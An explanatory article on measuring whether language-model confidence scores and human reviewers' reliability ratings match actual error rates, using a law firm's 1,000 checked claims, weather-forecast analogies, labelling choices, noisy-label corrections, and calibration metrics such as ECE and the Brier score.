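# Testing language-model confidence against error rates, and eliciting calibrated reliability ratings from human reviewers

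## Token probabilities, errors and reviewers' ratings: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time and computes a probability for each piece. Much of what these models write is correct, but some of it is wrong, and the wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as the right ones. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for content presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the model's sources.

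Two kinds of number might help a reader find the errors. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that people read as the probability that some part of the output is correct. Software computes it from the probabilities just mentioned or by other means. A reliability rating is the same sort of number, but it comes from a reviewer, usually a professional, who checks the text before anyone uses it. Both are easy to produce, but neither deserves trust until someone has compared it with a sample of text that people have already checked.

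### From scores to words

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words. Rare words tend to split into several tokens. In the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn.", an example from Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two ("Mang" and "ione"), and "flugelhorn" is four. The word "trumpet", by comparison, is a single token. A surname or a case citation therefore often has several probabilities, one for each token.

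At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose a model has written "The court dismissed the" and, to keep the sums small, has only four tokens to choose from. With made-up scores the result looks like this:

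| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appeal | 3 | 66.2% | 86.7% | 48.6% |
| claim | 2 | 24.4% | 11.7% | 29.5% |
| case | 1 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| banana | −2 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 4.0% |

The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that each new probability depends on the user's prompt and on what the model has already written. An error can therefore affect the words that follow. Once a draft has named the wrong judge, for example, words that fit that judge become more likely.

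Software often reports the log-probability, which *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) defines as the logarithm of the token probability. For "appeal" at temperature 1, the log-probability is about −0.41, and raising e to that power gives back the probability, 0.66.

The effect of temperature suggests that these percentages are about words. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards common tokens, and one above 1 moves it towards rare tokens (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). In the table, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the probability of "appeal" from 49% to 87%, although nothing in the court's files has changed.

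### How likely the word, how likely the claim

A claim is a single statement in the output that someone can check and find right or wrong. People often confuse how likely a word was to come next with how likely the claim is to be true.

In a civil case in the US federal courts, a party ordinarily has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, or 60 days if the United States or one of its agencies is a party. Suppose a model is drafting a memo on a suit against a federal agency and has written "The notice of appeal is due within". The 30-day rule appears far more often in legal text than the exception, so the model might give "30" a probability of 0.91 and "60" a probability of 0.06, with every other token in the sentence above 0.9 (all invented figures). The claim would be false if the model sampled "30", even though every token in it had a high probability, and true if it sampled "60", which had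 a probability of only 0.06.

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) shows this confusion in practice. It describes an auditing tool that colours each token by its probability (dark green from 0.8 upwards, light green from 0.6, yellow from 0.4). The bands are called confidence tiers and are meant to let auditors see at a glance when a model is "guessing". In the appeal memo, the tool would colour the false "30" dark green, while the true "60" would fall below the yellow band. The tool also checks separately whether the sources support each claim, and only that check bears on truth.

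In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper, Wagner and Abend (2025) trace the mistake to a hidden assumption that what people say matches what is true. They cite work in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green. Few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. Their main example is a coin that lands heads, say, 60% of the time, for which three answers are defensible. A model that imitates text should give "heads" the probability with which people write it, which need not be 60%. A model that aims to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible should give "heads" a probability of 1.0, because always guessing the likelier side wins most often. Only a model that reports the odds should give 60%. A probability of 1.0 on the word "heads" can therefore be correct for a model that guesses tosses but badly wrong as a statement about the coin. Wagner and Abend would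 rather have the model write the probability in its answer, but whether the written numbers are any better needs testing.

The distinction also has a compact mathematical form. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) writes $y$ for a claim, $C=1$ if it is factual and $C=0$ if it is not, $p_1(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ for the probability of that text among factual and non-factual claims, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the overall shares of the two. Bayes' rule then gives the quantity a reader wants:

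$$P(C=1 \mid y) = \frac{\pi_1\,p_1(y)}{\pi_1\,p_1(y) + \pi_0\,p_0(y)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of the text, whether or not it is true, which is roughly what an ordinary language model estimates. The probability that the text is true is the fraction of that total that comes from factual claims. The size of the total doesn't determine this fraction. For example, "The limitation period is six years" is a common sentence that is right in some memos and wrong in others, while a sentence a thousand times rarer may be right whenever it occurs.

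Several phrases can have the same meaning, and a language model splits probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of "computer" and "PC". Each takes probability from the other, so a correct answer can end up with a low probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical illustration. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable of the two phrases changes, but the total for the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times. That total is the probability that the model produces a phrase with the urgent meaning. In Dixon's illustration, a correction fitted on separate cases converts it into a 0.51 probability that the patient's state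 is urgent.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes three reasons a token's probability might be low. The model could have made a different claim at that point, used a different word for the same thing, or stated a different fact. Only the last is related to error. For example, after "Chuck Mangione", the token "plays" competes with "was" and "wrote", so a low probability for "plays" isn't evidence that he doesn't play the flugelhorn. Token probabilities carry some information about mistakes, but how much has to be measured.

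### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

Weather forecasters have long assigned probabilities to yes-or-no events, and the terms for grading those probabilities also apply to the probability that a claim is true. Forecasters begin by defining the event, which for rain is an amount that a gauge can measure. Marsh (2007), in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, explains that a 30% chance of rain in a US National Weather Service forecast means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inch at a particular point over a stated period.

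The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared almost 13 million rain forecasts with the rain recorded at 734 American weather stations over two years. It rained in about 22% of the 12-hour periods and about 31% of the 24-hour periods, so a base rate depends on what counts as one case.

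Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its one-day forecasts of 80%. A dry day after a 70% forecast is not an error, so only a record of many such days can reveal miscalibration.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher numbers to the days when it rains than to the days when it does not, whatever the numbers are. Three imaginary forecasters, each covering the same 100 days with rain on 22 of them, show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart:

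| Forecaster | What the forecaster states | What happens | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% every day | Rain on 22 of 100 days | Perfect | None |
| B | 90% on 20 days, 5% on the other 80 | Rain on 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 | Perfect | Good |
| C | 60% on the same 20 days, 1% on the other 80 | Rain on 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 | Poor | Same as B |

Forecaster A's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Forecaster C looks worse but is far more useful, because a listener who has C's record can recover B's forecasts by reading every "60%" as 90% and every "1%" as 5%. No such correction would make A's forecasts useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a language model like A, which always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model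 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

What a probability tells the reader also depends on the base rate. Bickel and colleagues found that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed the public would take this to mean "no idea". But it rained in only 22% of periods, so a 50% forecast meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. When claims are usually right, a reviewer's rating of 50% means that a claim is less likely to be right than most, and it should be read as a serious warning.

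### One event, two forecasters

A model's confidence score and a reviewer's reliability rating are both probability forecasts that a claim is correct, just as a weather forecast gives the probability of rain. For example, the model might give a claim 0.95 and the reviewer might give it 0.80. Someone later checks the claim and records 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures need only a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each case, and the arithmetic is the same whether a machine or a person supplied the confidence score.

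A probability given to a claim in a finished memo can be scored in the same way as a forecast of tomorrow's rain. The claim is already true or false, while the rain is still undecided, but the scoring requires only that whoever states the number does not yet know the answer. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, recommends its methods for estimates as well as forecasts, and for fields other than weather.

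Meteorologists have compared forecasts made by people and machines. At The Weather Channel, human forecasters worked on the forecasts for one to six days ahead and rarely changed the later ones, which came from computer guidance. Bickel and colleagues measured skill, meaning improvement over always stating the base rate. Skill was positive through day seven and negative on days eight and nine, and they concluded that the human forecasters seemed to add a good deal. The comparison is imperfect because later days are harder for both people and machines to forecast, but that doesn't justify a negative score, since stating the base rate of 22% every day would have scored zero.

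For a fair comparison, the model's score and the reviewer's rating must cover the same claims and use the same definition of "correct". The comparison must also specify what the reviewer could consult, because someone who opens the cited case has information that the software may have lacked, and which of the model's confidence measures is being tested. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) tests three: the probability of the answer's own tokens, the probability of the word "True" when it follows the answer, and a confidence that the model writes out in words or figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one kind can be well calibrated in a model where another is not.

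### Who has to check, and what it costs

A lawyer who signs a memo is responsible for every citation in it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evaluations in which leading models presented invented cases and court decisions with complete confidence, and others in which medical answers contained wrong drug dosages. A physician has to catch such an error before it reaches a patient. Programmers have it somewhat easier because they can check some things in seconds by running a test, but only if somebody thought to write one.

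Developers can't be counted on to publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. Even if a developer did publish a calibration figure, it would apply to the developer's own test questions, which may differ greatly from a particular firm's memos.

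The firm could check every claim, but if looking up one claim takes six minutes, 1,000 claims take 100 hours, and the firm could probably have written the memos itself in that time. If it checks nothing, errors can get through. Most professional reviewers check only some of the claims, so they need a way to choose which ones.

### The running example: 1,000 claims

Suppose a law firm takes 1,000 claims from memos that a language model drafted, and lawyers check every one. They find 900 correct and 100 wrong. These figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy; real error rates vary widely with the model and the task.

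The base rate of correct claims is 90%, so a reviewer who approves every claim is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Software that gives every claim a 0.90 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated on this sample, but it doesn't help distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones either. The unit matters here, as it did for rain. If each memo contained 20 claims and errors were independent, only about 12% of memos (0.9^20) would be free of errors.

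Now suppose the firm has a score that separates more reliable claims from less reliable ones. The score is 0.98 for 600 claims, of which 588 are correct; 0.85 for 300, of which 255 are correct; and 0.57 for the last 100, of which 57 are correct. In total, 900 claims are correct, and each score matches the fraction correct in its group. Checking the 100 lowest-scoring claims takes ten hours and finds 43 errors. Checking the lowest 400 takes 40 hours and finds 88, whereas 400 claims picked at random would contain about 40. The remaining 12 errors are among the 600 claims scored 0.98. Finding them would take another 60 hours, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one wrong claim could harm the client.

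## Deciding what counts as an error and labelling a sample

The law firm's count of 900 correct claims and 100 wrong ones depends on decisions the lawyers made before they started checking. They had to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins, what to check each claim against, and how to label a citation that is right except for the page number. Other reasonable decisions would give a different error rate for the same memos, and a score that matches one rate won't match the others.

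### Choosing the unit

A checker can judge single tokens, spans (continuous stretches of text, such as a name or a date), lines of code, claims or whole answers. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 50 memos with 20 claims each, every claim is 25 tokens long, and each wrong claim contains three wrong tokens, perhaps a surname or a date. The error rate then depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Number of units | Wrong | Share wrong |
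|---|---|---|---|
| Token, marking only the wrong words | 25,000 | 300 | 1.2% |
| Token, marking every word of a wrong claim | 25,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| Claim | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Whole memo | 50 | about 44 | 88% |

One wrong token makes a whole memo wrong, and the last row again assumes that errors are independent. If the errors were clustered, as few as five memos could contain all 100.

Real errors cluster. RAGTruth is a collection of 17,790 model answers, based on source documents, with the hallucinated spans marked. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 such spans in the collection's 2.3 million tokens. The spans average 9.4 tokens, so about 5.4% of tokens are hallucinated. After a hallucinated token, the next one is also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a sound one. The average answer has about 129 tokens,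 so if errors occurred independently in each token, fewer than one answer in 1,000 would be clean. But at least a quarter of the answers are clean, because 13,277 spans can appear in at most 13,277 answers. The firm can't work out the base rate for answers from the base rate for tokens, so it has to count errors in the unit it means to use.

The best unit to label is usually the one that somebody will act on. A lawyer looks up a claim and then keeps or corrects it, so claims suit the memos. Whole answers suit short factual questions, where the answer is a single claim. Programmers work with lines, and one way to label code is to mark as wrong only the lines that the smallest correct fix would change. Claims also need a rule for how to split them. "The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that the clause was void" could be one claim or three (the court, the year and the holding), and if the firm counts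 it as one, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong.

### Carrying a claim's label down to its tokens

Testing token probabilities directly requires a label for every token, but people mostly judge whole claims. The easy solution, giving each token the label of its claim, marks correct tokens as errors. In the earlier sentence about the appeal deadline, it marks "the", "of" and "within" as errors, though only "30" is wrong.

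Marking harmless function words as wrong in this way can make a good score look bad. A perfect detector would give the 300 wrong tokens in the table a score of 0 and all the others a score of 1. If it were graded against labels that cover whole claims, it would seem to miss 2,200 of 2,500 errors. It would also look overconfident, because about 9% of the 24,700 tokens it scored 1 would be labelled wrong. A detector trained on these labels would learn to flag harmless words.

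Marking only the words at fault avoids this, but it needs its own rules. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* counts a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters lie inside a marked span. Sometimes the faulty words are hard to identify. If a memo says that Smith sued Jones when Jones sued Smith, an annotator could mark either name, both names or the whole clause. If the model left out a "not", there is no wrong word to mark.

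Software that splits text into claims often rewrites them, so they no longer line up with the original tokens. For this reason, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes labelling entities, such as names and dates, directly in the original text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second language model as a critic to identify faulty fragments. The critic often paraphrases or lengthens what it quotes, so the method restores each fragment to its original wording before labelling the tokens.

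Even with exact labels, scoring token by token can make a detection method look worse than it is. Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, scored each word by comparing it with the words a larger model predicted there. One answer wrongly placed the town of Speichersdorf in the Black Forest. Their method flagged "Black" but missed "Forest", because "Forest" naturally follows "Black". It also flagged "212°F" in a wrong boiling point but missed the "(100°C)" after it, which correctly converted the wrong figure. Counted in words, the method found only half of "Black Forest". A reviewer who saw "Black" highlighted would have checked the whole name, so when the flags are meant to guide reviewers, it's fairer to count one error and one detection.

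### What to check against

"Correct" can mean several different things, depending on where the labels come from:

| Source of labels | What it can establish | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A program gives the expected output on the inputs tried | Faulty code passes if no test covers the fault; a bad test rejects good code |
| Reference documents | A given document supports the claim | A true claim that the document omits looks wrong; an outdated document supports a false one |
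| Web search | Public pages support the claim | Pages copy each other's mistakes; obscure facts stay unsettled |
| Expert adjudication | Qualified people agree after looking | Experts are costly, get tired and disagree |
| A second model | Another model accepts the claim | It may share the first model's mistakes |

The same claim can be labelled correct or wrong depending on the source it's checked against. For example, a memo might accurately summarise a textbook on a rule that a court has since overturned. Its claim would match the textbook but be wrong under current law. A firm checking whether its memos are safe to send should use current law, while a developer checking whether a model sticks to its documents should use the textbook. Either is fine as long as the model's confidence score and the reviewer's rating are tested against the same source.

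Before anyone labels the memos, the firm should write down its rules, including whether a wrong page number counts as an error and the date as of which the law must be correct. Two lawyers could then reasonably read each cited case separately, with a third settling their disagreements. This is slow, so the firm may want a model to label most of the sample. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities*, a person independently checked 50 of the labels a model had assigned after searching the web, and agreed with 84% of them. With only 50 labels, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%, and a disagreement doesn't show whether the person or the model was wrong.

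Repeating the labelling reduces mistakes that vary from one pass to the next. The critic in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reviews each output several times to even out differences between its critiques. But repetition won't catch a false date that the critic accepts every time.

### Mu-SHROOM: when annotators disagree

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology, has run two contests in which several people labelled the same text. In the first, five annotators labelled each of 4,000 outputs as a whole; the outputs came from translation, paraphrasing and definition-writing systems (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024). The task in the 2025 contest, Mu-SHROOM, was to locate hallucinations within texts in 14 languages. It drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams.

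Mu-SHROOM's annotators marked spans by hand, and the organisers turned the marks into two sets of labels. A soft label is a probability equal to the share of annotators who marked the text. Suppose that, in the sentence about Speichersdorf, three of five annotators mark "Black Forest", one marks "Black Forest mountain region", and one marks nothing. "Black Forest" then gets 0.8 and "mountain region" gets 0.2. A hard label keeps only the text above 0.5, which here is "Black Forest".

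The organisers reported high disagreement among the annotators, and the soft labels preserve it. But 0.8 in this example is the share of annotators who marked the words, not the probability that the words are wrong. The annotator who marked "mountain region" agreed with the others about the geography but marked a longer span. A system that reproduced the soft labels perfectly would be predicting where annotators place span boundaries as well as what is false.

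For the hard labels, the organisers scored systems by intersection over union, which is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "Black Forest" (12 characters including the space) and a system marked only "Black", the system scores 5/12, or 0.42. The organisers broke ties with Spearman's rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the soft labels (Savelli and colleagues report a Pearson correlation instead). Neither correlation tests calibration, because halving all of a system's probabilities leaves both unchanged.

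The English results also show how much the base rate matters. Savelli and colleagues got an overlap of 0.311 on the 154 test answers, which came from three fairly small models. Marking every word scored higher, at 0.349. The overlap from marking every word is the share of the text that annotators marked, so they marked about 35% of the average answer as hallucinated. Marking nothing scored 0.032, which is what five clean answers out of 154 would give if the scorer awards full marks for leaving a clean answer unmarked. If so, about 97% of the answers contained an error. The team's method was still more informative than marking everything, because it had a correlation of 0.324 with the soft labels and marking everything had none.

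The organisers have continued to use spans. In *Second Call for Participation*, Mickus (2026) announced a successor in four languages for models that handle both images and text.

### How wrong labels distort the result

Mistakes in the labels can make a good score look bad, or hide a fault in a poor one. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out the effect. Let $m$ be the share of claims at a given score that are truly correct, $a$ the chance that a labeller approves a wrong claim, and $b$ the chance that the labeller approves a correct one. Then

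$$\text{share labelled correct} = a + (b-a)\,m$$

Suppose the firm's labellers approve 30% of wrong claims and 98% of correct ones. Each score in the running example matches the true accuracy exactly, but the labels give a different impression:

| Score | Truly correct | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 96.6% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 87.8% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 68.8% |

The score now looks slightly overconfident at the top of its range and much too underconfident at the bottom. If the firm adjusted it to fit these labels, claims that are right 57% of the time would get a score of 0.69. Hanada and Futami's experiments confirm that adjusting a score to fit uncorrected labels can make its true calibration worse.

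Labelling more claims doesn't help, because the firm would only measure the 68.8% more precisely. A majority vote among three labellers helps a little. If they make those mistakes independently, the majority would approve about 22% of wrong claims instead of 30%, and the bottom group would still appear to be 66% correct. Lawyers who trained together and use the same database probably make some of the same mistakes, so the vote would probably help even less.

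If the firm knows $a$ and $b$, it can recover the true share by subtracting $a$ from the observed share and dividing by $b-a$. For the bottom group, (0.688 − 0.30)/0.68 gives 0.57. The firm can estimate the two rates by having a panel of senior lawyers recheck a random sample of the labels. Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate them without knowing any true answers. Two labellers check the same claims, which the firm splits into a high-score and a low-score group. In each group, the firm records how often each labeller approves and how often both do. That gives six observed frequencies for six unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the true accuracy of each group. One labeller's approvals aren't enough, because a high approval rate could mean either that the memos are good or that the labeller is lenient.

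The method works only if the two labellers make their mistakes independently, the two groups differ in true accuracy, and each labeller's error rates do not depend on the score. The last condition is doubtful in practice because low-scoring claims may also be the hardest to check.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats a simpler case, in which every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. With only two possible labels, the true accuracy of a group is $(a-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$, where $a$ is the observed accuracy. The firm needs to know only the average rate of wrong labels in each group, not which labels are wrong. Such noise does the most harm at the top of the scale. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a group that is 98% correct appears to be 88% correct, so an accurate confidence score looks badly overconfident.

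Wrong labels do a different kind of harm when developers use them to build the score. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted the labels used to train a classifier and to adjust its confidence. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% wrong it was 24.3 points below. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring direction, was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% wrong, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. Each noise level had a single run, and the design can't separate the effects of bad training labels from those of bad adjustment labels.

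### How many claims to label

For a simple estimate of accuracy, the number of independent claims needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected accuracy, $d$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 460 claims.

"Independent" is a strong condition, and claims from the same memo rarely meet it. If the model misread the facts of the case on page one, several later claims may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with the intra-document correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if claims in a document are unrelated and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong overall and $\rho$ is 0.2. Finding one wrong claim in a memo then raises the chance that another claim in it is wrong from 5%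 to 24%. With $m$ now standing for the number of claims taken from each document, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five claims per memo and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the firm needs about 820 claims from about 165 memos. With 20 claims per memo, it would need about 2,200 claims. One claim from each of 460 memos would be enough, so spreading the sample over more memos saves money when labelling is the main expense. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a firm should estimate the correlation from its own pilot sample.

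The accuracy measured in the running example is therefore less precise than it looks. If the 1,000 claims were independent, the 90% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points. If they came from 50 memos, with a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same memo, they would carry only as much information as about 208 independent claims, and the margin would be about 4.1 points. The problem is worse with tokens. If each RAGTruth token's label depended only on the previous token's label, about 18 tokens would carry as much information as one independent token.

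Testing calibration takes more labels than estimating overall accuracy because each range of scores needs enough labelled claims of its own. The 100 claims that scored 0.57 give a margin of error of nearly 10 points, even if they are independent. Reducing that to five points would take about 380 claims from that range alone.

### Three ways to spoil the sample

Labelling only the claims that somebody has already flagged is easiest, because a reviewer is going to check them anyway, but it produces a biased sample. If the firm labelled only the 100 lowest-scoring claims, it would find that 43% were wrong and might conclude that the model is hopeless, and it would learn nothing about the 57 errors among the other 900 claims. The firm can detect this bias by comparing average scores, which here would be 0.57 for the labelled sample and 0.90 for the whole queue.

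The firm can still check a larger share of low-scoring claims than of high-scoring ones if it draws claims at random from every score range and weights the results. Suppose it checks 100 claims at each of the three scores and finds 98, 85 and 57 correct. The plain average is 80%. Weighting the groups by their real sizes (600, 300 and 100) gives the correct average, 90%.

Dropping the claims that nobody can verify is harder to notice, because the spreadsheet looks tidier afterwards. Lawyers often can't establish that a case is invented, since no database can confirm that a case doesn't exist anywhere. Suppose the lawyers had given up on 60 of the 1,000 claims and found 890 of the other 940 correct. They'd report an accuracy of 94.7%, although the true figure could be anything from 89% to 95%. A gap between the number of claims drawn and the number labelled is a sign that claims were dropped.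 *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* includes an "Insufficient Information" label, which at least keeps a record of such claims. The firm should report how many claims it couldn't verify and give the accuracy both with all of them right and with all of them wrong.

Labellers should also not see the score. A lawyer who sees 0.98 beside a claim may only skim the cited case, and any error the lawyer misses is recorded as a correct claim. If the lawyers missed half of the 12 errors in the top group, its measured accuracy would rise from 98% to 99%. Hanada and Futami's correction can't fix this, because it assumes that labelling mistakes don't depend on the score. The firm can test for the problem by hiding the score on a random half of the claims and comparing how many errors the lawyers find in each half at the same score. It can also use seeded items, which are claims whose correctness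 it already knows, to check whether lawyers miss more of the planted errors when they see a high score.

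## Measuring whether confidence matches error rates

Once the firm has labelled its 1,000 claims, it can test any confidence score against them. The score in the earlier example matched the share of correct claims at every level, which real scores rarely do. Suppose the firm now tests a different score on the same claims, one that takes only the values 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50.

### The reliability diagram

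A reliability diagram sorts claims into groups with similar confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. For a calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram back to tables that meteorologists were making by 1920. With four groups, a table still works well:

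| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 215 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.900 | +0.008 |

The confidence score is off in every group, but comparing only the averages would hide this, because the mean confidence, 0.908, is almost equal to the accuracy, 0.900. The score implies 37 errors among the 850 claims at 0.90 or above, but the lawyers found 65. Among the other 150 claims, it implies 55 errors, but the lawyers found 35.

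Overconfidence in the highest-confidence claims is the more dangerous fault, because a busy firm would leave those claims unchecked. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separately examines code with a confidence of at least 0.8, which developers are most likely to use without further review, and finds that far less of it is secure than the confidence suggests.

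Some real scores also take only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values covered at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

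### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. For groups $k = 1, \dots, K$ with $n_k$ claims, average confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and $N$ claims in total,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert$$

For the firm's score this is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.048. On average, the stated confidence is 4.8 percentage points away from the accuracy of its group. If the differences keep their signs, the overconfident and underconfident groups mostly cancel, and the result is the 0.008 in the bottom row of the table. The two figures have the same size only when all the errors run in one direction.

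*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) interprets ECE by comparing the real labels with artificial ones, generated so that each claim is correct with exactly the probability its score states. ECE is the largest possible difference between the real and artificial labels in how often an event happens, where the event can depend on a claim's score and its label. In the firm's data, the event with the largest difference is "wrong at 0.90 or above, or correct at 0.70 or below". It happens for 180 of the real claims, compared with 132 expected from the stated confidences, a difference of 48 in 1,000.

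A low ECE doesn't by itself show that a score is informative. Giving every claim 0.90, the uninformative score described earlier, produces an ECE of zero. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse". Even giving every claim 0.93, which is slightly too high, produces an ECE of 0.03, still lower than that of the firm's score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can make the ECE deceptively good.

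### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct claim with a confidence of 0.98 adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.98² = 0.9604. The sum over all 1,000 claims is 89.04, so the Brier score is 0.0890. A lower score is better, but the score is hard to interpret until it is split into parts.

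In a group with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average squared difference is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term comes from stating the wrong number. The second remains even when the number is right, because some claims in the group are correct and others are wrong. Averaging over the groups and writing $\bar a$ for the base rate gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

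Calibration here is a penalty, so a smaller value is better. Resolution is a credit for separating claims into groups whose accuracy differs from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the scores can't change it. The split is exact when all the claims in a group have the same score, as they do here. Groups that span a range of scores leave a small remainder.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Resolution |
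|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.6 × 0.03² = 0.00054 | 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.00150 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.00040 | 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.00040 |
| 0.70 | 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.00100 | 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.00100 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.00200 | 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.00200 |
| Total | 0.0039 | 0.0049 |

Uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.0039 − 0.0049 + 0.09 = 0.0890, as before. In each of the three lower groups, the penalty equals the credit. For instance, the claims at 0.70 were 80% correct, which is as far from the stated 0.70 as from the base rate of 0.90. Assigning 0.90 to every claim in these three groups would have given the same Brier score, so the whole advantage over assigning 0.90 to all claims comes from the top group.

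A Brier score depends heavily on the base rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty* gives the example of a rainforest, where someone who forecasts a 95% chance of rain every day will get a low Brier score without knowing anything about the weather. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the score with the result of always stating the base rate:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}$$

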